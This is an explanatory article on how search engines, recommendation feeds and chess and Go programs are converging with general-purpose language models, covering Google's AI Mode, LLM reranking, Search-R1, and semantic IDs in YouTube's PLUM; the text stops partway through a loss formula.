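# How search engines, recommendation feeds and game-playing programs are merging into general-purpose AI models

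## What were these systems built to do, and what does it mean for them to merge?

Search engines, recommendation feeds and game-playing programs all pick a few good options out of a very large number. A search engine such as Google or Bing picks web pages in answer to a typed query. A recommendation feed, such as YouTube's home page or the stream of clips in a short-video app, picks items the user has not asked for by name. A game-playing program picks a move in chess, Go or some other game. For decades, separate groups of engineers built these systems, with different data and measures of success.

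General-purpose AI models, which came later, learn from broad data and can do many different tasks on instruction. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. People now ask them many of the questions they used to type into a search engine, and companies are rebuilding feeds with the same kind of neural network. In July 2026, Liu asked in *The Generative Turn in Search and Recommendation*, a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, whether search and recommendation are "finally converging into a single foundation model". The answer depends a good deal on what counts as converging, which is hard to settle without knowing how each system works.

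### Search engines

The fullest public account of how Google Search works comes from *United States v. Google* (2024), an antitrust ruling in which a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. A search engine first crawls the web, using a program that fetches the pages on a starting list, follows their links to new pages, and repeats the process. Crawling never ends, because pages keep changing and, as Google explains in a guide for website owners, the web has no central registry. The engine stores copies of the pages in an index, a database it can search far faster than the live web. Only pages in the index can appear in the results.

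When a query arrives, the engine corrects the spelling, adds synonyms and marks phrases that belong together. It then retrieves and ranks matching pages. According to the court's figures, Google indexes hundreds of billions of sources out of trillions of possible ones. For a common query, the retrieval system cuts these to tens of thousands, the ranking system scores several hundred of them closely, and the user sees about ten.

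Google says it uses hundreds of factors to judge a page's relevance, including the user's location, so "bicycle repair shops" brings up different results in Paris and in Hong Kong. Much of the score comes from what earlier users did. Navboost, a long-standing part of Google's ranking, stores which documents people clicked after which queries, and according to the 2024 ruling Google trains it on 13 months of this data. Newer components handle queries with few recorded clicks. One of them, RankEmbed BERT, is trained on 70 days of search logs and on scores from human raters, the trade site Search Engine Roundtable reported in 2025. Clicks are indirect evidence at best, so Google also records whether and how soon the user comes back to the results page, because a quick return suggests that the page was no use.

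### Recommendation feeds and the cascade

A recommendation feed has to pick a handful of items from a catalogue that may hold billions. It has no query, so it relies on what the user has watched, clicked or bought before, and on circumstances such as the time and the device.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system that recommends videos in two steps. One neural network generates candidates, and a second ranks them. Engineers call this a cascade, in which lightweight models select candidates from a large collection and more computationally demanding models rank the few that remain. Google Search narrows hundreds of billions of pages to ten in the same way.

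The first stage is fast because the company can do much of the computation in advance. In a common design, a network turns each user and each item into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Training moves a user's embedding close to those of the items the user goes on to choose. The company can compute and store the item embeddings beforehand, so when a request arrives, the system only has to look up the items nearest to the user. *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs*, a survey of industrial systems, describes a design like this at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. A ranking model examines the user and the item together, which catches more, but it has to run afresh for every pair, and that takes too much computation for a whole catalogue.

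Real cascades often have more than two stages. *UniRec* (2026) reports that a six-stage system at Kuaishou narrowed 8,000 candidate videos to 3,000, then 500, 100, 10 and finally 6, based on logs from early 2024.

The ranking score is usually a forecast of engagement, which is measured by behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. YouTube's ranker forecast viewing time. It used weighted logistic regression, according to a blog summary that shares the paper's title, *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016). Ordinary logistic regression learns the odds of a click (clicks divided by non-clicks). The weighted version weights each click by the time the person then spent watching.

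Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times, and 20 people click on it and watch for five minutes on average. The weighted odds are 100 minutes over 980 non-clicks, or about 0.10, which is close to the average number of minutes watched per showing. Another video, with a lurid title, gets 60 clicks from 1,000 showings, but people leave after 30 seconds. Its weighted odds are 30 over 940, or about 0.03. A ranker that predicted only clicks would put the lurid video first, while one that predicts viewing time puts it second. The choice of measure therefore affects which videos rank highest, even when the network and the data stay the same. Many companies predict several kinds of engagement at once and add the predictions together, using weights chosen by people.

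A known weakness of cascades is that later stages cannot recover an item that an early stage drops, however highly the final ranker would have scored it. *OneTrans-V2* (2026) points out that engineers conventionally design, train and serve the stages independently, so they can rate the same item differently. This problem motivates much recent work on merging the stages.

### Game-playing programs

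The design of most chess programs goes back to the mathematician Claude Shannon. He began *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) by explaining why a computer cannot calculate every possible game. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

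A program therefore looks ahead a few moves, stops, and uses an evaluation function to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Shannon's example gave 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, took off half a point for each badly placed pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. The position's value to White is White's total minus Black's. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight and White has four more legal moves, the position is worth 5 − 3 + 0.4 = 2.4 to White.

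Look-ahead search uses these estimates to choose a move by examining possible future moves and replies. In Shannon's smallest example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, which leaves White with +1, −7 or −6, depending on White's move. White should therefore play the move that guarantees +1, even if another move would lead to a better position should Black blunder. This rule is called minimax because White maximises the minimum score that Black's replies allow.

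Programs save time with a refinement called alpha-beta. If a program has found a move that guarantees White +1, and then finds a reply to the next move that leaves White at −7, it can skip the remaining replies to that second move, because none of them can make it better than the first. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, uses this classic design, combining alpha-beta with an evaluation function (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

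This approach failed at Go for a long time because nobody could write a good evaluation function for the game. The programs that succeeded learned theirs, at first from records of human games and later by playing against themselves. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned by self-play, shows how much a learned evaluation can reduce the amount of searching. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it searched 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* nonetheless ranks AlphaZero as the stronger player.

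Such comparisons use the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. It turns the gap between two ratings into a forecast. If player A leads player B by d points, A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76, and a 400-point lead to 0.91, or about 10 game points won for every 1 lost. After each game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K sets the size of the change. With K at 20, a player who leads by 200 points gains about 5 points for winning and loses about 15 for losing. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have met each other or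 common opponents. A 2,800 rating from a pool of computer programs may not represent the same strength as a 2,800 rating from human tournaments.

### What the three have in common

| System | Input | Output | Objective | Source of feedback | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | A query, plus location, language and device | About ten ranked links | Relevance to the query | Clicks, quick returns to the results page, human raters | Fractions of a second |
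| Recommendation feed | The user's history and circumstances | An ordered list of items | Engagement | Clicks, likes, replies, viewing time | Fractions of a second |
| Game-playing program | The current position | One move | Winning | The result of the game | Often seconds or minutes per move |

Each system uses a score to choose from a large set of options. That score now comes largely from training, whereas Shannon had to guess his numbers. Search engines and feeds also have to respond quickly, within hundreds of milliseconds according to Liu, and in under 50 milliseconds for some systems. These limits make it hard in practice to use a large model in either.

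Some of the scores are more trustworthy than others. A chess program's forecast can be checked against the result of the game, which the rules define clearly. Search engines and recommendation feeds predict clicks or viewing time as substitutes for things the company cannot observe, such as whether a page answered the question or whether a viewer was glad to have watched a video. A system can therefore get better at predicting clicks without getting better at answering questions or recommending videos people are glad they watched.

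### General-purpose models

Today's chatbots run on language models, which work on tokens, usually words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. It repeats this step hundreds or thousands of times to produce a long answer.

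The network that computes the probabilities is nearly always a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. At each layer, a transformer computes how much each token in a sequence should count in interpreting each of the others, then blends their information in those proportions. The 2024 ruling in *United States v. Google* gives an example from Google's search engine. When someone types "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets", the transformer helps establish that the person wants a vacuum cleaner rather than an apartment or a pet.

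Training has two phases. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, mostly from public web pages, and has it predict each next token. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. After each batch of text, the training program slightly adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers inside the network, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. Nobody has to label the text by hand, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text.

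A pre-trained model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers first show it examples of the behaviour they want, such as questions with good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward score. Each answer the model produces gets a score, for example from a program that checks mathematical results or from a second model that has learned which of two answers people prefer. AlphaZero's training also used reinforcement learning, with wins and losses as the reward. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on an international scientific assessment of AI, developers increasingly use post-training to make models more capable.

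The finished weights stay fixed until someone trains them again. *United States v. Google* (2025), the court's later ruling on remedies in the same case, discusses the consequences at length. A model whose training data ends in October 2024 has no record of anything that happened in 2025, and retraining on newer data takes weeks or months. Models are also unreliable about rarely mentioned facts and can produce plausible falsehoods where their training data is sparse.

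A language model works much like the older systems. It scores a large set of options, in its case tokens, and picks one of the best. A chess move is already a short string of characters, and a video or song can be represented by a semantic ID, a short sequence of tokens that names an item in a catalogue. Once the options are in this form, the same mechanism can in principle choose among them.

### Three senses of merging

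Systems merge by **shared method** when they use the same kind of network or training but have different weights. A video site trains a transformer on viewing histories to predict the next video, much as a chatbot's maker trains one on text to predict the next token. The two networks share a design, but neither can do the other's job. Recommendation systems have long borrowed methods from language processing, and *Improving Recommendation Systems & Search in the Age of LLMs* traces this from Word2vec, an early method for turning words into lists of numbers, through to transformers. Similarly, DeepMind used one design, AlphaZero, for chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

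In **tool use**, a general-purpose model calls a separate system and uses what it returns. For example, when someone asks a chatbot about this morning's news, the model writes a search query and sends it to a search engine. The software adds text from the results to the model's input, and the model uses that text to compose an answer. Microsoft's chatbot uses Bing this way, according to testimony in the 2025 ruling. The search engine's index and ranking system are still used to find and order the results.

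A **single model** is one set of trained weights that does jobs that used to need several systems. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes one at the streaming service Yandex Music that replaced more than 15 candidate generators, a preliminary ranker and a final ranker. In the company's own online experiment, the number of active users rose by 1.41% and response time stayed about the same.

A single model need not be general-purpose. Gryphon-v2, for example, only recommends music. Even mergers this narrow were uncommon in mid-2026. *UniPinRec* (2026), from the image-sharing service Pinterest, reports very few production systems in which one model both retrieves and ranks. OneTrans-V2 partly merges these steps, keeping the stages of the cascade but running them as three tasks of one transformer. A model that wrote essays, chose songs from a catalogue and played strong chess, all with the same weights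 and no outside help, would be a much larger step.

Arguments about merging often go wrong because a claim is true in one sense and false in another. "This assistant plays chess better than any human" may be true of an assistant that passes each position to Stockfish, but false of the model alone. "AlphaZero plays three games" is true only of the method, which trained a separate network for each game. "Google ranks pages with a large language model" was partly true, based on evidence from the 2023 trial. Google had by then added MUM, a language model it trained on web text and some click data, as one of many ranking signals, but the court found that such models had not replaced Navboost.

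The sense of "merge" also determines where a fault lies and how far a repair reaches. When systems share a method, a better way of training chatbots doesn't improve a feed until someone retrains the feed's own network. When a model uses search as a tool, errors in the search results pass into the answer, because such products treat the results as fact, according to a Microsoft witness in the remedies case. Fixing those errors takes a better index, and retraining the model may not help. In a single model, every job depends on the same weights, so adjusting the model for one job can change how it does the others.

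## How did answering a web search become a job for a general model?

Search engines first used language models to help interpret queries and score pages. Google did not begin using one to write answers for the general public until 2024.

### From matching words to interpreting them

Early search engines ranked pages by the words they shared with the query. A match on a rare word is stronger evidence that a page is relevant than a match on a common one. A standard measure of rarity is ln(N/n), where N is the number of pages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of a million pages, "dandelion" might occur on 1,000 and "the" on 900,000, so their weights would be 6.9 and 0.1. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that engineers still use, combines such weights with how often each word occurs on a page and corrects for the page's length.

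Counting words says little about whether a page is any good. Google's founders, Brin and Page (1998), added evidence from links in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. Their PageRank formula gives a page A the score

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)),

where T1 to Tn are the pages that link to A, C(T) is the number of links on page T, and d is usually 0.85. A link from a page with a score of 4 and eight outgoing links contributes 4/8 = 0.5. A link from a page with a score of 1 and no other outgoing links contributes 1. If A has only these two incoming links, its score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 1.5, or about 1.43. Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts with a guess and repeats the calculation until the numbers settle.

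As engineers added more signals, they gradually turned to machine learning to decide how much each should count. Burges and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural network at Microsoft to give each page a score s. The probability that page i belongs above page j is 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))), which is the Elo formula on a different scale, with pages in place of players. If page i scores 2 and page j scores 1, the probability is 0.73. When human raters prefer page i, training adjusts the network's weights to raise that probability.

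Google says RankBrain, launched in 2015, was the first deep learning system it used in Search. RankBrain relates words to concepts, so a search describing the animal at the top of a food chain can return pages about apex predators. BERT, a transformer that Google added in 2019, takes more account of small words and word order. For the query "2019 brazil traveler to usa need a visa", Google's older system had overlooked the "to" and returned pages for Americans visiting Brazil. Google expected BERT to help with about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google said MUM, introduced in 2021, could generate language as well as interpret it, but at first used it for limited tasks, such as recognising the many names of Covid vaccines across more than 50 languages.

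Up to this point, search engines and chatbots had merged only in the methods they used. Google was using transformers to interpret queries and score pages, but the user still received a list of links.

### AI Overviews and AI Mode

In May 2024, after a year of trials, Google began showing AI Overviews to users across the United States. An AI Overview is a summary, written by a version of Gemini, that appears above the ordinary results for some queries. AI Mode, which has its own tab, replaces the ranked list with a written answer that includes links, and people can then ask follow-up questions. Google opened AI Mode to paying American subscribers as an experiment on 5 March 2025, according to *Explaining AI Mode*, a trade-press guide (Rijo, 2026). Google released it more widely in the United States that May and expanded it globally in October.

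Google redesigned its search box in May 2026. According to Google's *A new era for AI Search*, the box now expands to fit long questions, suggests ways to phrase them, and accepts images, files, videos and browser tabs as well as text. On the same day, Google made Gemini 3.5 Flash the default model in AI Mode worldwide and let people move from an AI Overview straight into an AI Mode conversation. It also announced "information agents", which monitor the web for something the user has described, such as a flat that meets a list of requirements, and send a written update when they find it. Like a feed, these agents deliver updates without a new query.

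At the launch, Google changed only the default model within AI Mode and told users they would "continue to get a range of results from Search", but many people repeated the mistaken claim that AI Mode had become the default form of Google Search. Two weeks later, a test version of the Chrome browser briefly sent address-bar searches straight to AI Mode. Google's vice president of search engineering called this an error and said the company had no plans to make AI Mode the default in Chrome, according to a forecast of the ranked page's future in Search Engine Journal (2026).

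### One question, step by step

AI Mode gives the model text from search results before the model writes an answer, as Microsoft's chatbot does with Bing. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets the model use pages published after its training ended.

Google's documentation for website owners uses the example "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Gemini, a general-purpose model, first splits the question into narrower queries about choosing a herbicide, removing weeds without chemicals and preventing them from coming back. Google calls this query fan-out. One request can produce tens, hundreds or even thousands of sub-queries, according to a Google executive whom Rijo cites.

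The search engine, a specialised system, then looks up each sub-query in its index to find candidate pages and ranks them. Google does not publish how it combines the resulting lists, but a common method elsewhere is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a page 1/(60 + r) points for each list in which it holds rank r. Suppose a university's lawn guide comes third for herbicides, fourth for chemical-free removal and third for prevention. A shop's page comes first for herbicides and appears in neither of the other lists. The guide scores 1/63 + 1/64 + 1/63 = 0.047, and the shop's page scores 1/61 = 0.016. Under a rule like this, a page that covers several parts of a question can outrank the top page for any one part.

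Accounts differ on which ranking system does this work, though both candidates are specialised systems. Google credits its core Search ranking systems in its documentation. In May 2025, the marketing agency DEJAN published experiments suggesting that AI Mode uses FastSearch, which returns results faster but at lower quality. FastSearch came to light in the antitrust case and uses signals from RankEmbed, one of the newer ranking components in Google Search. Google has not confirmed DEJAN's conclusion. A faster system would make sense if one question can set off hundreds of searches, but that evidence is only circumstantial.

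Gemini then receives the question along with text from the retrieved pages and writes a single answer. For the lawn, it might recommend identifying the weeds, pulling them or applying a selective herbicide, and reseeding the bare patches, with links to supporting pages. The links let a reader check the advice, which may still be wrong. If the reader asks whether the herbicide is safe for dogs, Gemini uses the earlier conversation to identify the herbicide, and the process begins again.

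The general-purpose model now interprets the question and writes the answer, and it uses the search engine as a tool to find information. Fan-out gives the search engine more work, since one typed question can now require many searches. Because the model and the search engine are separate, Google can replace the model without rebuilding the index. AI Mode launched with a version of Gemini 2.0, moved to Gemini 2.5 in May 2025 and to Gemini 3 Flash that December, and then to Gemini 3.5 Flash. By August 2026, practitioners testing AI Mode reported that most users were getting Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Google does not name the default model in its documentation, so website owners may see answers change without knowing whether the model or the search results caused it.

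### Using a language model to reorder results

A general-purpose model can also take over part of the middle of the search process by reranking, which means reordering the pages found by a system that needs less computing power.

The simplest method scores pages one at a time. Software gives the model a query and a page, asks whether the page answers the query, and reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the page's score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The software can score many pages at once because each score is independent, but the model never compares one page with another.

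Alternatively, the model receives a numbered list of passages and lists their numbers from the best passage to the worst. This lets it compare passages directly, but the input is much longer, and the starting order can affect the result. Sun, Yan, Ma and colleagues (2023) tested this method in *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* For each query, they took the 100 passages that BM25 ranked highest. Since these were too many for one input, they had the model order passages 81 to 100, then 71 to 90, and so on up to 1 to 20. A good passage near the bottom could reach the top in nine calls to the model.

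They measured quality with nDCG@10, which looks at the first ten results. Each passage earns its relevance grade divided by log2(rank + 1), so a passage in third place counts for half as much as it would in first. The total is then divided by the total for the best possible order, and a perfect ranking scores 100. On a 2019 set of web-search questions with relevance grades from human assessors, the scores were:

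| Ranking method | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| BM25 alone | 50.6 |
| GPT-3.5 reordering BM25's results | 65.8 |
| monoT5, a specialised reranker trained on labelled examples | 71.8 |
| GPT-4 reordering BM25's results | 75.6 |

GPT-4 beat the specialised reranker without training on this task. It may have seen the questions or passages during pre-training, so Sun and colleagues also built a small test from recent information, and GPT-4 came first on that too.

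Nine calls to a large model, made one after another, would take far too long for an ordinary results page. Sun and colleagues therefore used ChatGPT's orderings to train a specialised reranker with 440 million weights. On a broader collection of tests, it outperformed a reranker with three billion weights trained on human labels. A general-purpose model can thus improve a search engine by producing training data for a smaller model that runs in its place when the user searches.

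### Teaching a model when and what to search

In the simplest form of retrieval-augmented generation, software searches once, using the user's question, before the model starts writing. This often fails when the answer depends on a fact that the model has to find first. Someone might ask which country the inventor of the Elo rating was born in. A good first search would find the inventor's name, Arpad Elo, and a second would find his birthplace. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search in steps like this, using what one search finds to choose the next.

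*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng, Yue and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write search queries at any point in its reasoning. After each query, software paused the model, searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, added the top three passages to the model's input and let it continue. The model could then search again or give its final answer. It received a reward of 1 if that answer exactly matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Nobody labelled the individual searches as good or bad, so training reinforced whatever sequence of reasoning and searches had led to a correct answer.

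The text in the model's input came partly from the model and partly from Wikipedia, and ordinary training would have adjusted the weights as though the model had written all of it. Jin and colleagues therefore excluded the retrieved Wikipedia passages from that adjustment. Without this change, the model's average accuracy across seven sets of questions fell from 43.1% to 34.3%.

The experiment used Qwen2.5, a model with seven billion weights. It answered 30.4% of the questions correctly when software searched once beforehand, and 27.6% with reinforcement learning but no search. Combining search and reinforcement learning therefore did much better than either alone. The questions had short factual answers and the collection was a single encyclopedia, so the task was easier than searching the open web, where pages contradict one another and some exist to sell things. The reward was also crude.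 If the reference answer to the Elo question were "Hungary", the model would get no reward for "Austria-Hungary", even though Hungary was part of Austria-Hungary when Elo was born.

Commercial developers have used the same general approach. In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, an assistant that can spend many minutes searching and reading. OpenAI said it trained the assistant with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks. This kind of training puts the skill of searching into the model's weights, while the pages stay in a separate index.

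### How far the change has gone

In May 2026, Google reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode. Yet a widely cited estimate puts AI Mode at 0.34% of Google searches between January and April. Search Engine Journal inferred from the two AI Mode figures that a billion people had tried it but almost none had made it their starting point.

The estimate comes from SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026). SparkToro, which sells audience-research software, used data from Similarweb, a company that tracks the browsing of a panel of people. The estimate covers desktop and mobile browsers in the United States but excludes Google's mobile app.

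The two numbers can both be right because they measure different things. A person who opens AI Mode once a month and a person who uses it 20 times a day each count as one monthly user. Google said in 2025 that it handled more than five trillion searches a year, or roughly 417 billion a month. If 0.34% of those went to AI Mode, that would be about 1.4 billion searches, or between one and two for each of a billion users. This is a rough check, because it applies an American percentage to a worldwide total.

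The panel estimate may be somewhat low worldwide, judging by another of Google's figures. AI Mode had over 75 million daily users in the third quarter of 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Q3 Report*. If each made just one query a day, they would make about 2.25 billion a month, or 0.54% of 417 billion. The missing mobile app could explain some of the gap, as could the way the panel study counted searches. SparkToro wrote that 0.34% of searches "made their way to AI Mode", which may mean searches that began on the ordinary results page and continued in AI Mode. If so, the study might have missed questions typed directly into AI Mode.

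The panel data also ends before the new search box arrived, and Google says AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. A Search Engine Journal writer calculated that at that rate, a share of 0.34% would pass 40% in seven quarters, but called this the fastest conceivable case and expected growth to slow.

AI Overviews reach far more searches because people see them without choosing to. Similarweb found them on 43% of American searches in May 2026, up from 15% a year earlier. SparkToro's article gives a much lower figure, "20%+", and there is no standard way to measure this. Even by the lower figure, a general-purpose model now writes a summary above the ranked links for at least a fifth of American searches.

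Alphabet, Google's parent company, said in its third-quarter results on 28 October 2026 that search queries were growing at their fastest annual rate in five years. Chief executive Sundar Pichai credited the company's AI investments, in a statement reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), but did not give the rate. Google also did not explain how it counts queries in an AI Mode conversation, as Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) points out. If every follow-up counts as a query, longer conversations raise the total even when people are researching no more questions than before. The article's author runs a company that measures visibility in AI answers, but the objection holds regardless.

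Google's revenue from "Search and other" rose 12% from a year earlier to $63.35 billion, after growth of 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. (The $82 billion that Search Engine Roundtable calls search revenue is Google's total advertising revenue, including YouTube.) Chief business officer Philipp Schindler said currency movements were the largest cause of the slowdown. He also blamed weaker spending by some retailers, the end of a boost from the World Cup, and the growth of AI Mode, where queries earn less.

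Schindler also said that most AI Mode queries were "incremental", meaning that people would not otherwise have made them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (2026). Such queries cannot take revenue from ordinary search, so if AI Mode slowed revenue growth, at least some of its queries must have replaced searches that would have earned more. Google did not say how many searches were replaced or how much revenue this involved.

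Future estimates of AI Mode's share may be even harder to interpret. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call* in July, Pichai (2026) said Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. By October, the company was merging both with traditional Search, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

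## How can a language model recommend items from a catalogue?

When a chatbot answers from search results, the search engine finds the pages and the model only has to write about them. A model that recommends videos or products without a search engine must identify each item itself, and it can only output tokens. Titles are poor identifiers because many videos share the same one, and a model writing token by token can produce a plausible title that belongs to no video. Giving every item its own token would remove the ambiguity, but YouTube has billions of videos, and a language model's vocabulary usually has a few hundred thousand tokens at most.

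YouTube and Kuaishou now get round this with semantic IDs, short names built from a small, fixed set of tokens.

### One learned vector per item

Older recommenders store their item embeddings in a table, with one vector per item. They commonly score an item for a user by multiplying the user's vector and the item's vector number by number and adding the products (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Generative Recommendation*). If the user's vector is (2, 1), a video with the vector (3, 0) scores 6 and a video with the vector (1, 2) scores 4.

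Such a system grows mostly by adding rows. With 128 numbers per row, a million new videos add 128 million weights, none of which makes the system better at combining evidence. Each row also learns mainly from interactions with its own item, so a new video's row starts out useless. A language model has a fixed vocabulary and puts most of its weights in layers that every input passes through. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), which describes a new YouTube system, reports that the neural network makes up 0.4% of the weights in YouTube's best older retrieval model and 90% in the new one. Nearly all the other weights in the older model are in its table, and large tables need so much training data that training a large transformer on top of them takes a lot of computation.

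### Building a semantic ID

*Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval* (Rajput, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method in a system called TIGER. A pre-trained text encoder converts a product's title, price, brand and category into 768 numbers, which a second network compresses to 32. A procedure called residual quantisation then turns these 32 numbers into tokens.

It uses several codebooks, which are numbered lists of vectors. The program finds the entry in the first codebook closest to the item's vector, records that entry's number and subtracts the entry. It passes the remainder, or residual, to the second codebook and does the same again. In symbols, with r₀ as the item's vector and e_k as entry k of the current codebook,

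c_l = the k that minimises ‖r_l − e_k‖, and r_(l+1) = r_l − e_(c_l).

The recorded numbers c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on form the semantic ID. Here is a small example in two dimensions, with three codebooks of four entries each:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First codebook | (2, 7) | (8, 3) | (3, 1) | (7, 9) |
| Second codebook | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
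| Third codebook | (0.2, 0) | (−0.2, 0) | (0, 0.2) | (0, −0.2) |

Suppose a video about growing tomatoes has the vector (7.2, 3.9). The closest entry in the first codebook is entry 2, and subtracting it leaves (−0.8, 0.9). The closest entry to that in the second codebook is entry 3, and subtracting it leaves (0.2, −0.1). Entry 1 of the third codebook is closest to this remainder, so the video's ID is (2, 3, 1). The chosen entries add up to (7.2, 4.0), close to the original vector. A video about growing peppers, with the vector (7.1, 4.2), gets the ID (2, 3, 3). The two IDs share their first two tokens, so what a model learns about one video partly carries over to the other.

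TIGER trains its codebooks together with a network that reconstructs the original 768 numbers from the sum of the chosen entries. This training adjusts the entries to preserve as much information as possible. The first token ends up marking a broad category. When Rajput and colleagues used a first codebook of only four entries for Amazon's beauty products, most of the hair products fell under one of them.

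Each extra codebook multiplies the number of possible IDs. Four codebooks of 256 entries give 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 = 4,294,967,296, or about 4.3 billion IDs, and the model needs only 1,024 new tokens to write them. (Rajput and colleagues put the figure at about 4 trillion, which is a thousand times too high.)

Two items with almost the same content can get the same ID, which is called a collision. TIGER therefore describes the content with three tokens and uses a fourth as a tie-breaker, so two products that share (7, 1, 4) become (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1). YouTube accepts some collisions, and 96.7% of videos have a unique ID under its newer scheme.

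### Generating IDs that exist

To train TIGER, Rajput and colleagues replaced each product in a shopper's history with its semantic ID and had a transformer predict the next product's ID, token by token. In this approach, called generative retrieval, the model generates the IDs of candidate products, so the system no longer has to compare a user's vector with an index of item vectors.

A feed needs a list of items, so the software uses beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial IDs at each step. Suppose the first token could be 2, with a probability of 0.6, or 4, with a probability of 0.4. If the most likely continuation after 2 has a probability of 0.3 and the most likely after 4 has 0.9, the complete IDs have probabilities of 0.18 and 0.36, so a program that kept only the most likely first token would miss the more likely item.

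The model can also write an ID that no item has. TIGER's test catalogues held only 10,000 to 20,000 products, so almost all possible IDs were unused, but only 0.1% to 1.6% of its top ten predictions were invalid. Software can discard the invalid IDs and generate a few more.

*Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) describes a stricter remedy, which stores the valid IDs in a prefix tree that branches at each token. If the only IDs that begin with 2, 3 are (2, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 3), the software sets the probability of any third token other than 1 or 3 to zero. Engineers can also leave items out of the tree, for instance because they are too old. However, AI chips are poorly suited to following branches from one memory location to the next, so simple versions of the method are too slow for practical use on them.

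Researchers test a recommender by hiding the items each person chose next and checking whether it recommends them. Recall@K is the share of the hidden items that appear in the first K recommendations, averaged over all tests. If someone went on to watch four videos and the top ten recommendations include one of them, recall@10 for that person is 0.25. When each test hides only one item, recall@K is the same as the hit rate, the share of tests in which the hidden item appears in the first K recommendations.

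On Amazon's beauty products, TIGER's recall@5 was 0.0454, compared with 0.0387 for the best older method, but its recall@10 was almost no better (0.0648 against 0.0647). When Rajput and colleagues gave the products random IDs of similar length, recall@5 fell to 0.0296. Much of the benefit therefore came from similar products sharing tokens in their IDs. TIGER could also recommend products missing from its training data, because a new product gets its ID from its description.

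TIGER had only about 13 million weights and learned from shopping histories alone. It used the method of language models but not the weights of an existing one.

### YouTube starts from Gemini

PLUM, which He and colleagues described in October 2025, does use such weights. They adapted models from Google's Gemini 1.5 family. The main version has about 4.2 billion weights but uses only about 900 million of them for each token.

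Its semantic IDs draw on more than one embedding of each video, so they can reflect pictures and sound as well as text. The first codebook has 2,048 entries, and each later one has half as many as the one before, since less remains to be described. Training also makes the IDs more similar for videos that often appear in the same viewing histories, even if their content has little in common. In a simplified test, the new IDs raised recall@10 from 12.3% to 14.4%. Without the co-viewing signal, recall@10 was 12.6%.

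He and colleagues added the ID tokens to Gemini's vocabulary and then continued the model's pre-training, using next-token prediction on about 260 billion tokens of new material. Half the examples were viewing histories, in which video IDs alternate with details such as the channel and how much of the video the person watched. The other half linked IDs to titles, descriptions, speech transcripts and topics, in sentences like "Video [ID] has title (en): [title]". These sentences connect the new tokens, which start with no learned meaning, to words the model has already learned.

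Fine-tuning then trained the model to predict the next video a person clicked. For a clicked video v whose ID has the tokens s₁ to s_L, the loss is

−Σ r(user, v) × log P(s_t | context, history, s₁ … s_(t−1)), summed over t from 1 to L.

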